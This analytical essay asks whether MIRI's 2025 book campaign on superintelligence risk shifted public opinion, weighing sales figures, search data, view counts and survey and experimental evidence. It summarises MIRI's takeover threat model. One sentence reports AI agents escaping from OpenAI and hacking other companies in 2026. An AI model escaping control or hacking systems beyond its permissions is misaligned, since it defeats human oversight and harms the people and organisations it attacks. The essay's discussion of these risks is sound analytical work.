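# Did MIRI's 2025 Campaign Change Public Opinion on Superintelligence?

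## The campaign and what a shift in opinion would mean

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2025 it campaigned for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The centrepiece was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares (2025). The book argues that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people" to prevent it. It is hard to establish whether regular people changed their minds, partly because "changed their minds" can mean several things.

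From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe (MIRI, 2025). Its researchers came to think the work was going far too slowly, and in 2023 the group began turning to communications and governance research. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend research on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). The group stayed small, with about seven full-time communications staff in late 2025, counting both authors. The whole organisation expected to spend roughly $7.1 million that year.

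The communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published in May 2024 was aimed first at policymakers and their staff, and at the general public because elected politicians want to please them. It already included plans for a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. MIRI also admitted that it could not easily measure what op-eds, podcasts and interviews achieved, so it would try all of them. At the end of 2025, it still planned to hire someone to measure which messages worked.

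### What MIRI asked for

MIRI staff set out the case most compactly in *The Problem*, an online explainer that predates the book. They argue, roughly, that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because solving long, difficult problems requires it. Developers "grow" modern AI through training and do not design its inner workings, so, the argument goes, they have no reliable way to install the goals they want. On this account, a system with the wrong goals would treat people as obstacles or raw material and would defeat them. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively soon.

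MIRI therefore asked for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, lasting at least until scientists agree that humanity can build it and survive. MIRI thinks the safety research needed to reach that point could easily take several generations of researchers. As an immediate step, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", which would mean tracking the relevant computer hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing who can order a shutdown. MIRI hoped this would attract broader support than the ban itself.

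MIRI also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside the book. The treaty would bar member states from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone in their territory to do so. A new international agency would monitor any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a processor common in AI data centres. The drafters stress that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. MIRI explains that they wrote the draft for a world whose leaders already accept the danger, and did not expect anyone to pass it soon. A fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, followed on 18 November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and would let people keep using current, safe AI applications.

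MIRI's wording varied, which matters when reading polls. The page *March to Stop Superintelligence* on the book's website calls for a treaty to "ban" development. On its own site, MIRI asks supporters to lobby for an "urgent, international pause on frontier AI development". A respondent who hears "pause" may picture six months, but the halt MIRI has in mind could last longer than the respondent's lifetime. The word "superintelligence" is also a problem. In the draft treaty it covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and few people would oppose a ban on that. "AI smarter than humans" is vaguer and less frightening, so a pollster who used that phrase would be asking a different question.

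### From May to December 2025

The campaign began in May 2025, when MIRI announced the book and its publisher, Little, Brown, started taking preorders. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger wrote that his colleagues saw two immediate causes of the race to build superintelligence: too few people know about the danger, and some who do are afraid of looking silly if they talk about it. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares called the project "our big push to get the world onto a different track". Both men asked MIRI's existing followers to order early, because preorders count as first-week sales and so help decide a book's place on the bestseller lists.

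In its July newsletter, MIRI described the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". By then Yudkowsky had appeared on Robinson Erhardt's podcast and Soares had given an interview to Will Cain on Fox News. Two online events for people who had preordered the book followed on 10 August and 4 September.

The book reached American shops on 16 September and British ones two days later. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, MIRI said a primary goal was "to get people talking about the situation", by which it meant everyone, not only policymakers and technical people. The launch coverage included a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, an excerpt in *The Atlantic* and an appearance by Soares on Steve Bannon's *War Room*. Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and Hank Green also had one or both authors on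 their shows. Bannon's and Klein's audiences overlap very little politically, so the campaign was not confined to one side. The book made the bestseller list, and MIRI counted views of the interviews in the millions.

Alongside the book, MIRI ran a free online supplement with a page for each chapter. *Resources for Introduction* says the material is meant for readers with a particular objection that the book did not answer, not for reading from end to end. The website also collects pledges for a march in Washington, which MIRI will schedule only if 100,000 people promise to come.

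### Four things that could shift

Saying that the campaign changed public opinion could mean that it changed awareness, importance, belief or support. Awareness is whether people have come across the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone. Importance is how high they rank the issue against others such as prices, health care or immigration. Belief is whether they think AI could end humanity, and how likely they think that is. Support is whether they favour a ban or a pause.

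Suppose a nurse hears Soares's argument for the first time on a podcast. She thinks there is perhaps one chance in fifty that he is right, and she goes on worrying about her rent. She already wanted the government to slow AI down because she expects it to take jobs at her hospital. If a pollster asked her before and after the podcast whether she had heard of the danger, her answer would change. But both times she would support a pause and name the cost of housing as the country's biggest problem.

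Reactions to the book also show that someone can know the argument, or be open to the policy, without sharing the belief. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book and thought its proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration, though he doubted that AI is on course to cause extinction. A reviewer for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, followed the whole argument and judged its central thesis unproven.

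MIRI needs some of the four more than others. In its 2024 strategy, it says that lawmakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which makes belief essential among lawmakers. It mainly needs pressure from the public, and importance probably matters most for that, since a voter who would choose "ban" in a survey but never thinks about the subject gives a senator little reason to act. Support is also the easiest of the four to misread. If it rose because people feared for their jobs, the polls would move in MIRI's direction even though the book's argument had played no part.

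Bensinger's second cause, the fear of looking silly, is hard to measure. If privately worried people began to say so in public, MIRI would have achieved something it badly wanted, but an anonymous survey might show no change.

### From a message to a national figure

For the campaign to have moved national opinion, people must have encountered its message, some of them must have changed their minds, and enough of them must have done so to show up in a national sample. The change must also be one that would not have happened anyway. The claim fails if any of these conditions is not met, and different evidence bears on each.

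Sales, search and audience figures are evidence of whether people encountered the message, but they tend to overstate its reach because one enthusiast who buys the book and watches four interviews can be counted several times. They are also subject to self-selection bias, because they count people who chose to engage. MIRI asked its existing community to place the early orders, so an unknown share of the first sales went to people who were already persuaded.

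Surveys and experiments on people who heard the message can test whether it persuades. Surveys of readers also suffer from self-selection, since someone who finishes a book with this title was probably curious or worried to begin with. A researcher can avoid this by randomly assigning people to read either the argument or something else, then comparing the two groups. Respondents may still give the answer they think the questioner wants, which is called a demand effect. A person who has just read about extinction and is then asked about it can guess what the researcher is looking for. Even an experiment free of both problems would not show how many people would have come across the argument on their own, or whether they would have read it to the end.

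The hardest requirement is probably scale. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, meaning that its result would fall within three points of the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. Comparing two polls of that size, taken before and after the campaign, involves the error in both, so a change smaller than about 4.4 points could be chance. If we generously assume that two million American adults heard the full argument and a fifth of them switched from no to yes on some question, that is 400,000 people out of roughly 260 million adults, or a shift of about 0.15 points. Pollsters would need more than 800,000 respondents in each poll to detect it. For a shift to be visible in polls of 1,000 people, a net total of about eleven million adults would have to switch.

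Readers and listeners alone are therefore unlikely to have moved a national poll. Any large effect would have to come through journalists, politicians, friends and other campaigners who repeated the argument. MIRI counted on this, and its staff thought people took the problem more seriously when they heard about it from sources they already trusted. That hope is reasonable, but the further the argument spreads from the book, the harder it is to separate MIRI's influence from that of the people who passed it on.

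The evidence on the size of any shift in opinion comes from national polls that repeat the same question in the same words. A single poll about a ban shows only the level of support on one date. Results also depend on how the pollster recruits respondents. For a randomly recruited panel, the pollster invites people by chance, for instance by writing to addresses drawn from a list of all households, so nearly everyone could have been picked. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to take surveys. The pollster weights a sample of them, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits nobody recorded, which could easily include an appetite for technology news. The margin of error doesn't cover this problem, because it measures only chance variation from sampling.

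Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what opinion would have been had MIRI never run the campaign. The autumn of 2025 also had many confounders, meaning other events or causes that could have produced the same change. In October the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, released a statement titled *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is reliably safe and has public support, which is close to MIRI's own request. Some confounders involved the book itself. The campaign group PauseAI held readings of it in four countries to build support for a treaty pausing frontier AI. Both organisations would have influenced someone who came away from the London reading convinced, and a poll could not separate their effects.

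The most useful comparison would be between a poll from before May 2025 and one from the last weeks of that year that asked the same question. A baseline from August would come after three months of publicity. Polls from 2026 are much harder to use because later events could also have changed opinion. In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents escaped from OpenAI that summer and hacked other companies. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September bills to ban superintelligent AI had appeared in both the United States and Britain.

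## Book sales, search interest and audience figures

The book reached seventh place on a *New York Times* bestseller list. That rank is a poor guide to how many people read the book, and a worse one to how many changed their minds. Much the same is true of the interviews' view counts. Both are evidence of awareness but have little bearing on belief, because people also buy books and watch interviews to mock them.

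### How many copies the book sold

The book ranked seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a forum post whose title abbreviates the book's. The hardcover list dated 5 October covers sales from the week the book was published. An archived copy, the Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), shows the book as a new entry just below Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which was then in its 78th week on the list.

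Neither MIRI nor the publisher appears to have announced how many copies the book has sold. In its year-end post, MIRI gave the book's rank, reviews and endorsements, but no sales figure. It said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book had earned, which was expected, since MIRI never meant it to make money.

The only pre-order figure is third-hand. A forum comment posted before publication relayed a report that someone at a question-and-answer session had put pre-orders at about 5,000. In May, Soares had passed on the publishers' rule of thumb that 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of making the list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be a big deal. If the 5,000 figure is right and orders did not surge in the last few weeks, the book made the list with about half of the 10,000 pre-orders.

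Better evidence comes from Circana BookScan, which collects sales of printed books from American shops, wholesalers and distributors. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not among BookScan's ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers for the week that ended on 20 September (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The list has no sales numbers, but the sales of the ninth book, David McCullough's *History Matters*, give a ceiling. A week later, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) gave that book's total as 15,205 copies, 5,988 of them from the second week, so it had sold 9,217 by 20 September. Yudkowsky and Soares's book ranked lower, so it sold at most about 9,200 hardcovers in its first week through the outlets BookScan covers.

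The true figure was probably lower. The *Times* keeps cookbooks and self-help off its hardcover nonfiction list, and five of BookScan's top ten were in those categories. Adding those five back would put the eighth book on the *Times* list at about thirteenth on BookScan's. In the following week, the thirteenth-placed book sold 7,562 copies and the fifteenth sold 6,006. A fair guess for the first week is therefore about 6,000 or 7,000 hardcovers, though the arithmetic establishes only the upper limit of 9,200.

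Sales then fell. In its second week the book was missing from BookScan's top 25, where the last title, *Guinness World Records 2026*, sold 3,694 copies, so it sold fewer than 13,000 hardcovers in its first two weeks. It was also missing from the Publishers Weekly chart in its fifth week, when a book needed just over 4,900 sales to make the list. For comparison, Kamala Harris's book sold 170,124 copies in the week ending 27 September.

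BookScan's chart leaves out e-books, audiobooks and British sales. The audiobook may have mattered, since it made Audible's best-of-the-year list. Counts of the same book can differ widely. Hershberger (2026), in *‘Regime Change’ Sells 300K Units in First Week*, reported that Simon & Schuster claimed more than 300,000 first-week sales for a book about Donald Trump's presidency, while BookScan recorded just under 78,000 hardcovers. If the same ratio held for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it would have sold at most about 35,000 copies in all formats in its first week. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because Simon & Schuster's number included unfilled orders.

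Estimates of later sales are mostly guesswork. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, a question titled *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* covered global sales over the first twelve months. In early 2026, bettors put the chance of sales between 20,000 and 99,999 copies at 78%, and between 100,000 and 499,999 at 18%. The site also displayed an "expected" figure of 201,991 copies, which is misleading because it is an average, and a few small bets on sales in the millions pulled it far above the range that most bettors favoured. These figures are not sales data, but they suggest that the bettors had no published total to use.

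### What a place on the list measures

The *Times* bases its bestseller lists on sales from Sunday through Saturday. In a statement that beSpacific reproduces from *Esquire*, the newspaper said it collects data from tens of thousands of storefronts and online retailers, and keeps their identities secret so that nobody can pressure them. Patrick Healy, who oversees standards at the paper, told Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, that the data cover the majority of book sales in the country. An older explainer in Slate adds that no list-maker tracks every sale, so even the national lists are estimates based on a sample. The *Times* publishes the books' rankings but not the number of copies sold.

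A rank therefore compares a book only with whatever else was selling that week. On BookScan's chart, a hardcover that sold 5,000 copies would have ranked seventeenth in the week ending 27 September but twenty-third in the week ending 18 October. A book can also make a bestseller list with fairly few sales. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* has Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, a critique of modern technology, at number eleven on what seems to be the list for the week after the book came out. BookScan recorded 4,181 sales of the book that week. Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold fewer copies, and other titles fill places eight to twelve, so it had probably dropped to thirteenth or lower, if it was still on the list.

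Pre-orders make a book look more popular at launch because retailers count them all as sales in the week of publication. The book went on pre-order in mid-May and came out about 18 weeks later. If 5,000 people ordered it in that time, they averaged fewer than 300 orders a week, far too few for a hardcover to reach a national chart. The same 5,000 orders could be enough if counted in one week. If most of them were for American hardcovers, they also made up more than half of the book's first-week sales on BookScan, and came from people who had decided to buy it before any bookshop displayed it.

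The *Times* treats bulk orders differently because it wants its lists to show what individuals are buying. Authors have tried to get round this for decades. In 1966, according to Horowitz-Ghazi, the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out which shops reported to the newspaper, sent her readers to them and bought copies there herself. In 1995 it emerged that the two men behind a business book had hired a firm to buy copies in quantity, and the *Times* began printing a dagger beside titles with bulk sales. One MIRI employee, promoting the book in a personal capacity, warned supporters that orders of more than about 50 copies could count against it, and asked them to buy only copies that someone would read.

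Safeguards of this kind cannot detect a community whose members each order one copy because someone they admire asked them to. Asking followers to buy a book is not dishonest, and most authors with a following do it. But it means the first-week rank partly measured how well MIRI could mobilise people who already agreed with it.

The rank itself was also useful to MIRI. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told Horowitz-Ghazi that being named a bestseller has a "snowball effect" on sales. When a reader of the forum post asked what the rank meant, given the book's few Amazon reviews, another replied that bookshops use the list to decide what to stock. *The Best-Seller List as Marketing Tool and Historical Fiction*, an older scholarly article, argues that people in the trade generally agree that the lists do not accurately reflect the country's top sellers,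 but that big publishers and booksellers have an interest in maintaining the lists' authority. The label "*New York Times* bestseller" probably did more than the sales themselves to get Soares interviews and congressional meetings.

### Buyers, readers and converts

Even an exact sales total would not give the number of readers. Some buyers never open the book, and others give up after a chapter or two. Enthusiasts buy several copies to give away, and unwanted gifts are perhaps the least likely books to be finished. But a library copy can have dozens of readers, and couples and friends share books.

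Yudkowsky had a large following long before 2025. One Manifold user pointed out that his Harry Potter fan fiction had nearly 18,000 ratings on the book review site Goodreads. Many of those fans had already encountered his views on AI. Sales to them did not create new believers, though the book may have sharpened their opinions or given them a copy to lend to sceptics.

Suppose, for illustration, that the book sold 60,000 copies worldwide, near the middle of the range that the Manifold bettors favoured, and that Americans bought 40,000 of them. If half of those buyers finished it, it had 20,000 American readers. If 8,000 of them already agreed with it and it persuaded a quarter of the other 12,000, it made 3,000 converts. Lending and libraries might double that to 6,000, but about eleven million people would have to change their answers to move an ordinary national poll.

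The assumptions could each be wrong by a factor of two or three without closing that gap. Sales could still matter in other ways, because some readers have more influence than others. A copy read by a senator's adviser might do more for a treaty than a thousand other copies, but the adviser's answer in a poll would count the same as anyone else's.

### Views of the interviews

The interviews must have reached far more people than the book did. MIRI described their audience in two ways in its year-end post. In the opening, it wrote that "millions have now viewed" interviews and appearances with one or both of the men. Further down, it wrote that the appearances "have received millions of views". The second claim is weaker, and it is the only one that a video platform can count directly. MIRI did not break the total down by show, but its named favourites included the interviews with Hank Green,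 Ezra Klein and Sam Harris, as well as *Breaking Points*, a political news programme, and *The World Unpacked*, a foreign-policy podcast.

Repeat viewing can account for much of the difference between the number of views and the number of people who watched. If ten of 100 viewers are devoted followers who watch ten interviews each, and the other 90 watch one each, the ten followers account for 100 of the 190 views. More than half of the views would then come from people who already knew the argument well before the campaign began. The actual share could be higher or lower, and it cannot be worked out from a total view count alone, even one in the millions.

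A second problem is that some of the audience would have been outside the United States, in countries such as Canada, Britain or India, because all these shows are in English and available online almost anywhere. That may suit MIRI, which wants an international agreement, but those viewers cannot affect an American poll. Platforms also record a view soon after a video starts, so someone who leaves an interview of an hour or more after five minutes still counts. That person may hear that AI could kill everyone but miss all the reasons for thinking so, and would then be more aware of the issue but could hardly be called persuaded.

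View counts underestimate the audience in some respects, because they count two people watching one screen as one view and exclude clips that other accounts repost. MIRI also mentioned that other video makers had explained parts of the book or brought it up in their own coverage. A count of Yudkowsky's and Soares's appearances would leave out those videos, which could have reached people who would never watch a long conversation with Yudkowsky.

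The type of audience probably matters more than its size. Sam Harris has warned about superintelligence for years, so many of his listeners had already heard the argument. Hank Green makes popular science videos, and most of his viewers subscribe for other subjects. An interview that drew his usual number of viewers might have introduced more people to the argument than a more widely viewed interview among people who follow AI.

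The people who run these shows can see more detailed figures. YouTube, for example, gives channel owners an estimate of how many different people watched a video, which countries they were in and how long they watched. If MIRI gathered those figures from a handful of hosts, it could replace "millions of views" with a rough count of Americans who had heard at least half an hour of the argument, though it would still have to ask them what they thought.

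### What Google Trends can show

Google Trends is a free tool that charts the relative popularity of search terms. People often misquote its numbers as counts of searches.

Google takes a sample of the searches made in a particular place and groups them by day, week or month. For each week, it calculates the share of sampled searches that were for the chosen term. If 40,000 out of a billion searches were for the term, the share is 40 per million. If a later week had 44,000 out of 1.1 billion, the share would still be 40 per million, and the chart would show no change. Google then sets the highest weekly share in the selected period to 100 and scales the other weeks to match, so a week with half the peak share gets 50.

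The score of any one week therefore depends on which other weeks are on the chart. Suppose that searches for Yudkowsky's name made up 40 per million in the week the book came out, and that this was the highest share in the last four months of 2025. Suppose also that he was in the news again the following summer, when the share reached 400 per million. (These numbers are made up.)

| Period on the chart | Highest share in the period | Share in release week | Score of release week |
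|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | 40 per million | 40 per million | 100 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | 400 per million | 40 per million | 10 |

The number of people who looked up Yudkowsky in September is the same in both rows. A campaigner could publish the first chart and a critic the second, and both would be accurate. Changing the location has a similar effect, because a score of 100 in California or Ohio marks only that state's own peak. The score also doesn't show how many people searched, since a term reaches 100 in its best week whether 500 people or five million look it up.

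Scores from the same chart are comparable. Google scales all the terms entered together to the highest point among them, so scores of 60 for one term and 30 for another in the same week mean that the first had twice the share of searches. To judge whether interest in the book was large, someone could chart its title with that of another book, such as *The Anxious Generation*. Charting it with "ChatGPT" would be useless because the book's line would stay flat at or near zero. Google works from a sample, so the same request can give slightly different results on different days. The differences are greatest for rare terms, so a careful user would repeat the request several times and average the results.

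The choice of search term matters even more. The obvious term, "superintelligence", is nearly unusable for measuring the campaign's effect. In the summer of 2025, between the book's announcement and its publication, Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and journalists covered its efforts to hire researchers at enormous salaries. Someone who typed "superintelligence" into Google that July could have been looking for news about Meta's hiring, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, or a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute then published its statement against superintelligence in October. A rise in searches over those months would be as consistent with these other explanations as with the campaign's success. Google Trends lists related searches, which helps a little, and lets users exclude searches containing a given word, such as "Meta".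 Neither feature would separate people who had heard of the danger from Yudkowsky from those who had heard of it from somebody else.

Almost nobody would search for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" except to find the book, and there was no book to look for before May 2025. Practically every search for the title is therefore a result of the campaign, either directly or through someone who passed the message on. For most other evidence of MIRI's influence, it is hard to say what would have happened anyway. But title searches miss interested people who searched for "Yudkowsky" or "AI book everyone dies", or who clicked on a link without searching. Searches for Yudkowsky's name would include some of these people, but also an unknown number of people looking for his Harry Potter fan fiction.

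*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI causing a catastrophe within a few years. Its title is distinctive enough to chart as a search term, although some people who enter it just want to know what AI will be like in 2027. The searches would mainly be useful as a comparison, because the scenario reached many of the same people as the book and was a competing influence on them. If searches for it were still high that summer, the book could not be credited with all the interest that followed.

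A useful chart for the campaign would show weekly US search interest from January to December 2025 in the book's title, Yudkowsky's name and one reference term, all in the same request. The height of the September peak relative to the reference term would give some idea of how widely news of the book spread, but how fast interest fell afterward would probably matter more. For most books that get a burst of publicity, searches peak sharply and the peak is gone within a few weeks, so a line that settled well above its spring level would be a sign of lasting attention. Even then, a search for the title shows only that the person wanted to know more about the book. Some would be readers, and others would be checking whether the book was meant seriously.

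### Wikipedia and the news

Wikipedia page views are actual counts, so unlike Google Trends figures, they do not change with the date range selected. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily figures for every article and tries to separate human visitors from automated ones. A researcher could total the views of the articles on the book, Yudkowsky and MIRI for each month of 2025.

Like video views, page views count visits rather than people. Figures for a single article are normally split by language, not country, so those for the English article on Yudkowsky combine readers in the United States and India. An article on the book is unlikely to be older than the book's announcement, which leaves no earlier readership to compare with. The article on existential risk from AI, meaning the danger that AI could cause human extinction or something equally irreversible, might be more revealing because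 it already existed and people who had just heard the argument for the first time may well have gone there. Daily figures would help more with attribution than monthly totals. If the article's readership jumped on the days when the biggest interviews came out, but not on the days in between, that would be fair evidence that the interviews had sent people to look further.

MIRI made its boldest claim about attention in December 2025, when it wrote that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now "routinely" mentions the possibility of rogue superintelligence. It also listed publications that had reviewed or discussed the book, including the *Guardian*, *The Times* of London, *Business Insider* and Bloomberg. The list is easy to confirm, but the claim about routine mentions is the impression of people who read AI news for work and notice mentions of their own subject.

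Testing that impression would require measuring the share of AI articles that mention the idea, rather than the number. Suppose that a group of newspapers ran 10,000 articles about AI in the spring, of which 200 mentioned that AI could escape human control, and 20,000 in the autumn, of which 300 did. Anyone following the subject would have noticed more mentions, but their share of AI coverage would have fallen from 2% to 1.5%. It would be easy to mistake a rise in the number of mentions for a rise in their share in 2025, because the total number of articles about AI was growing quickly.

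Someone would also have to read a sample of the articles, because a news archive search for "superintelligence" would return stories about Meta's hiring as well as extinction, and would count one agency report as fifty articles if fifty newspapers reprinted it. For the articles that discussed the danger, they could record which cited Yudkowsky, Soares or the book, which cited another source, and which gave any reason for the worry. That would show whether journalists were passing on MIRI's argument or only its alarming conclusion.

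A count of articles would include hostile and friendly ones alike. MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. The difference hardly matters for awareness, since even a scathing review can introduce readers to the argument. But hostile coverage could make people less likely to believe it, and a reader who first sees extinction from AI mocked in a bad review may be harder to persuade later.

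## Surveys and experiments on people who heard the argument

Researchers have tested how the argument affects people who hear it, which sales and view counts don't measure. They mostly used articles and headlines, and only once a talk about the book. In nearly all of these studies, people who had just heard that AI could end humanity rated the danger somewhat higher than they had before, or higher than a comparison group did. None of the researchers checked later whether the change had lasted.

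### The Harvard survey

The study closest to the campaign was done at a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, about ten weeks after the campaign ended. Soares talked about the book, and Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, questioned him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to an anonymous online survey taken just before the event and again just after it.

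Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In the conversation that followed, which lasted about 35 minutes, Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that today's chatbots learn from human writing, and so may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

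For the main survey question, respondents were told to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, and to estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and said how confident they were in the answer. They also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording of that question came from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in 2023 with the signatures of hundreds of researchers and executives.

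About 180 people attended. The first survey drew 129 responses and the second 113, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who had completed both. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the middle of its band, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer than before, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%.

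Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, an increase of two people in a group of 89. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The second survey also asked how much people had heard about the argument before that day. Those who had heard least moved most:

| Heard before the event | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
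| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The 89th person had heard nothing at all and, judging by the totals, also raised their estimate of the risk. The four groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with everyone else. After the event, the newcomers rated the risk higher than the self-described experts did.

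### How much of the shift to believe

Chance does not plausibly explain the overall pattern. If each of the 35 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability of 29 or more going up would have been about 1 in 17,000. Chance could easily explain the experts' four-point fall, which comes entirely from two people.

The study had no comparison group, such as people who took the same two surveys but spent the hour hearing about something else, or about AI from a speaker who did not mention extinction. Some people may revise a first guess just because they have had an hour to think about the question. Without a second group, the study can't separate that effect from the effect of what Soares said.

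Demand effects are a more serious worry. The audience was asked how likely AI was to kill everyone just after hearing a man argue that it probably will, while he was still in the room or had only just left. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to be agreeable, as Kestin and Soares point out, but people can want to agree with a speaker they liked even when nobody is watching. The larger shifts among people less familiar with the subject suggest real persuasion, because those people had the most to learn from the argument. Politeness explains the pattern almost as well, because people new to the subject have no earlier opinion to defend and may just go along with the speaker.

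Another difficulty is that respondents rated their earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone who had read a few articles might have answered "a moderate amount" beforehand, but "a little" after the talk showed them how much they had missed. If the people who learned most from the talk also lowered their ratings most, part of the gradient would come from the timing of the question rather than from any difference between newcomers and people who already knew the subject.

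The median jumped mostly because the answer bands are wide. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order, and it can take only seven values. If the 45th person's estimate rose from 58% to 62%, the reported median would rise from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares's abstract accurately gives the median after the event as 70%, but the 6.4-point change in the average is a much better guide to what happened. Even that is approximate, because any move between neighbouring bands in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points, however small the change of mind.

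Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because they had to leave early or because they found the talk unconvincing. If none of them changed their opinion, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points. If some of them came to think the danger was smaller, the average rise would be lower.

The audience was already far from typical before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%. Among American voters polled that July, 70% agreed with the "global priority" sentence, compared with 93% of this audience. Kestin and Soares attribute much of the gap to self-selection, since people chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. One in six said they had heard only a little about the argument,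 and nearly half said they had heard a great deal or were experts.

Soares gave the talk and wrote up the results with Kestin. The paper gives his affiliation on its first page. It also includes the experts who moved away from his view, which suggests that he and Kestin were not hiding inconvenient results. But a speaker who measures the effect of his own talk has a strong incentive to call a modest result meaningful, and the study had no comparison group, which a researcher with no stake in the answer would probably have insisted on.

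Kestin and Soares list as limitations the self-selected audience, the missing responses, the very small expert group, possible social pressure and the coarse bands, and say that one event with one speaker may not generalise. They do not mention the lack of a comparison group or of a later survey. The results therefore support a fairly narrow conclusion. Among people curious enough to come, many more moved towards Soares's view than away from it, and the average shift was probably about five points, some of which may have been courtesy. The audience did not come close to MIRI's figure of more than 90%, even though the question also counted outcomes short of extinction.

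The survey had no question about a ban or a pause, so it did not measure support for either. Agreement with the "global priority" sentence also doesn't show that people ranked the issue highly, because they never had to choose between AI and the cost of living.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Several randomised experiments had the comparison group that the Harvard survey lacked, but the largest were run before the book came out. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and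 misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. They also came to think that their "capability" question combined how likely a disaster was with how bad it would be, and asked about the two separately in later studies.

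The study mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as some critics of groups like MIRI believe. It found no consistent evidence of this. Respondents in every group thought AI much more able and more likely to cause present harms than to end humanity. Reading five headlines slightly raised belief that AI could end humanity, but extinction did not become respondents' main worry about AI.

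Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's online summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One focused only on the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

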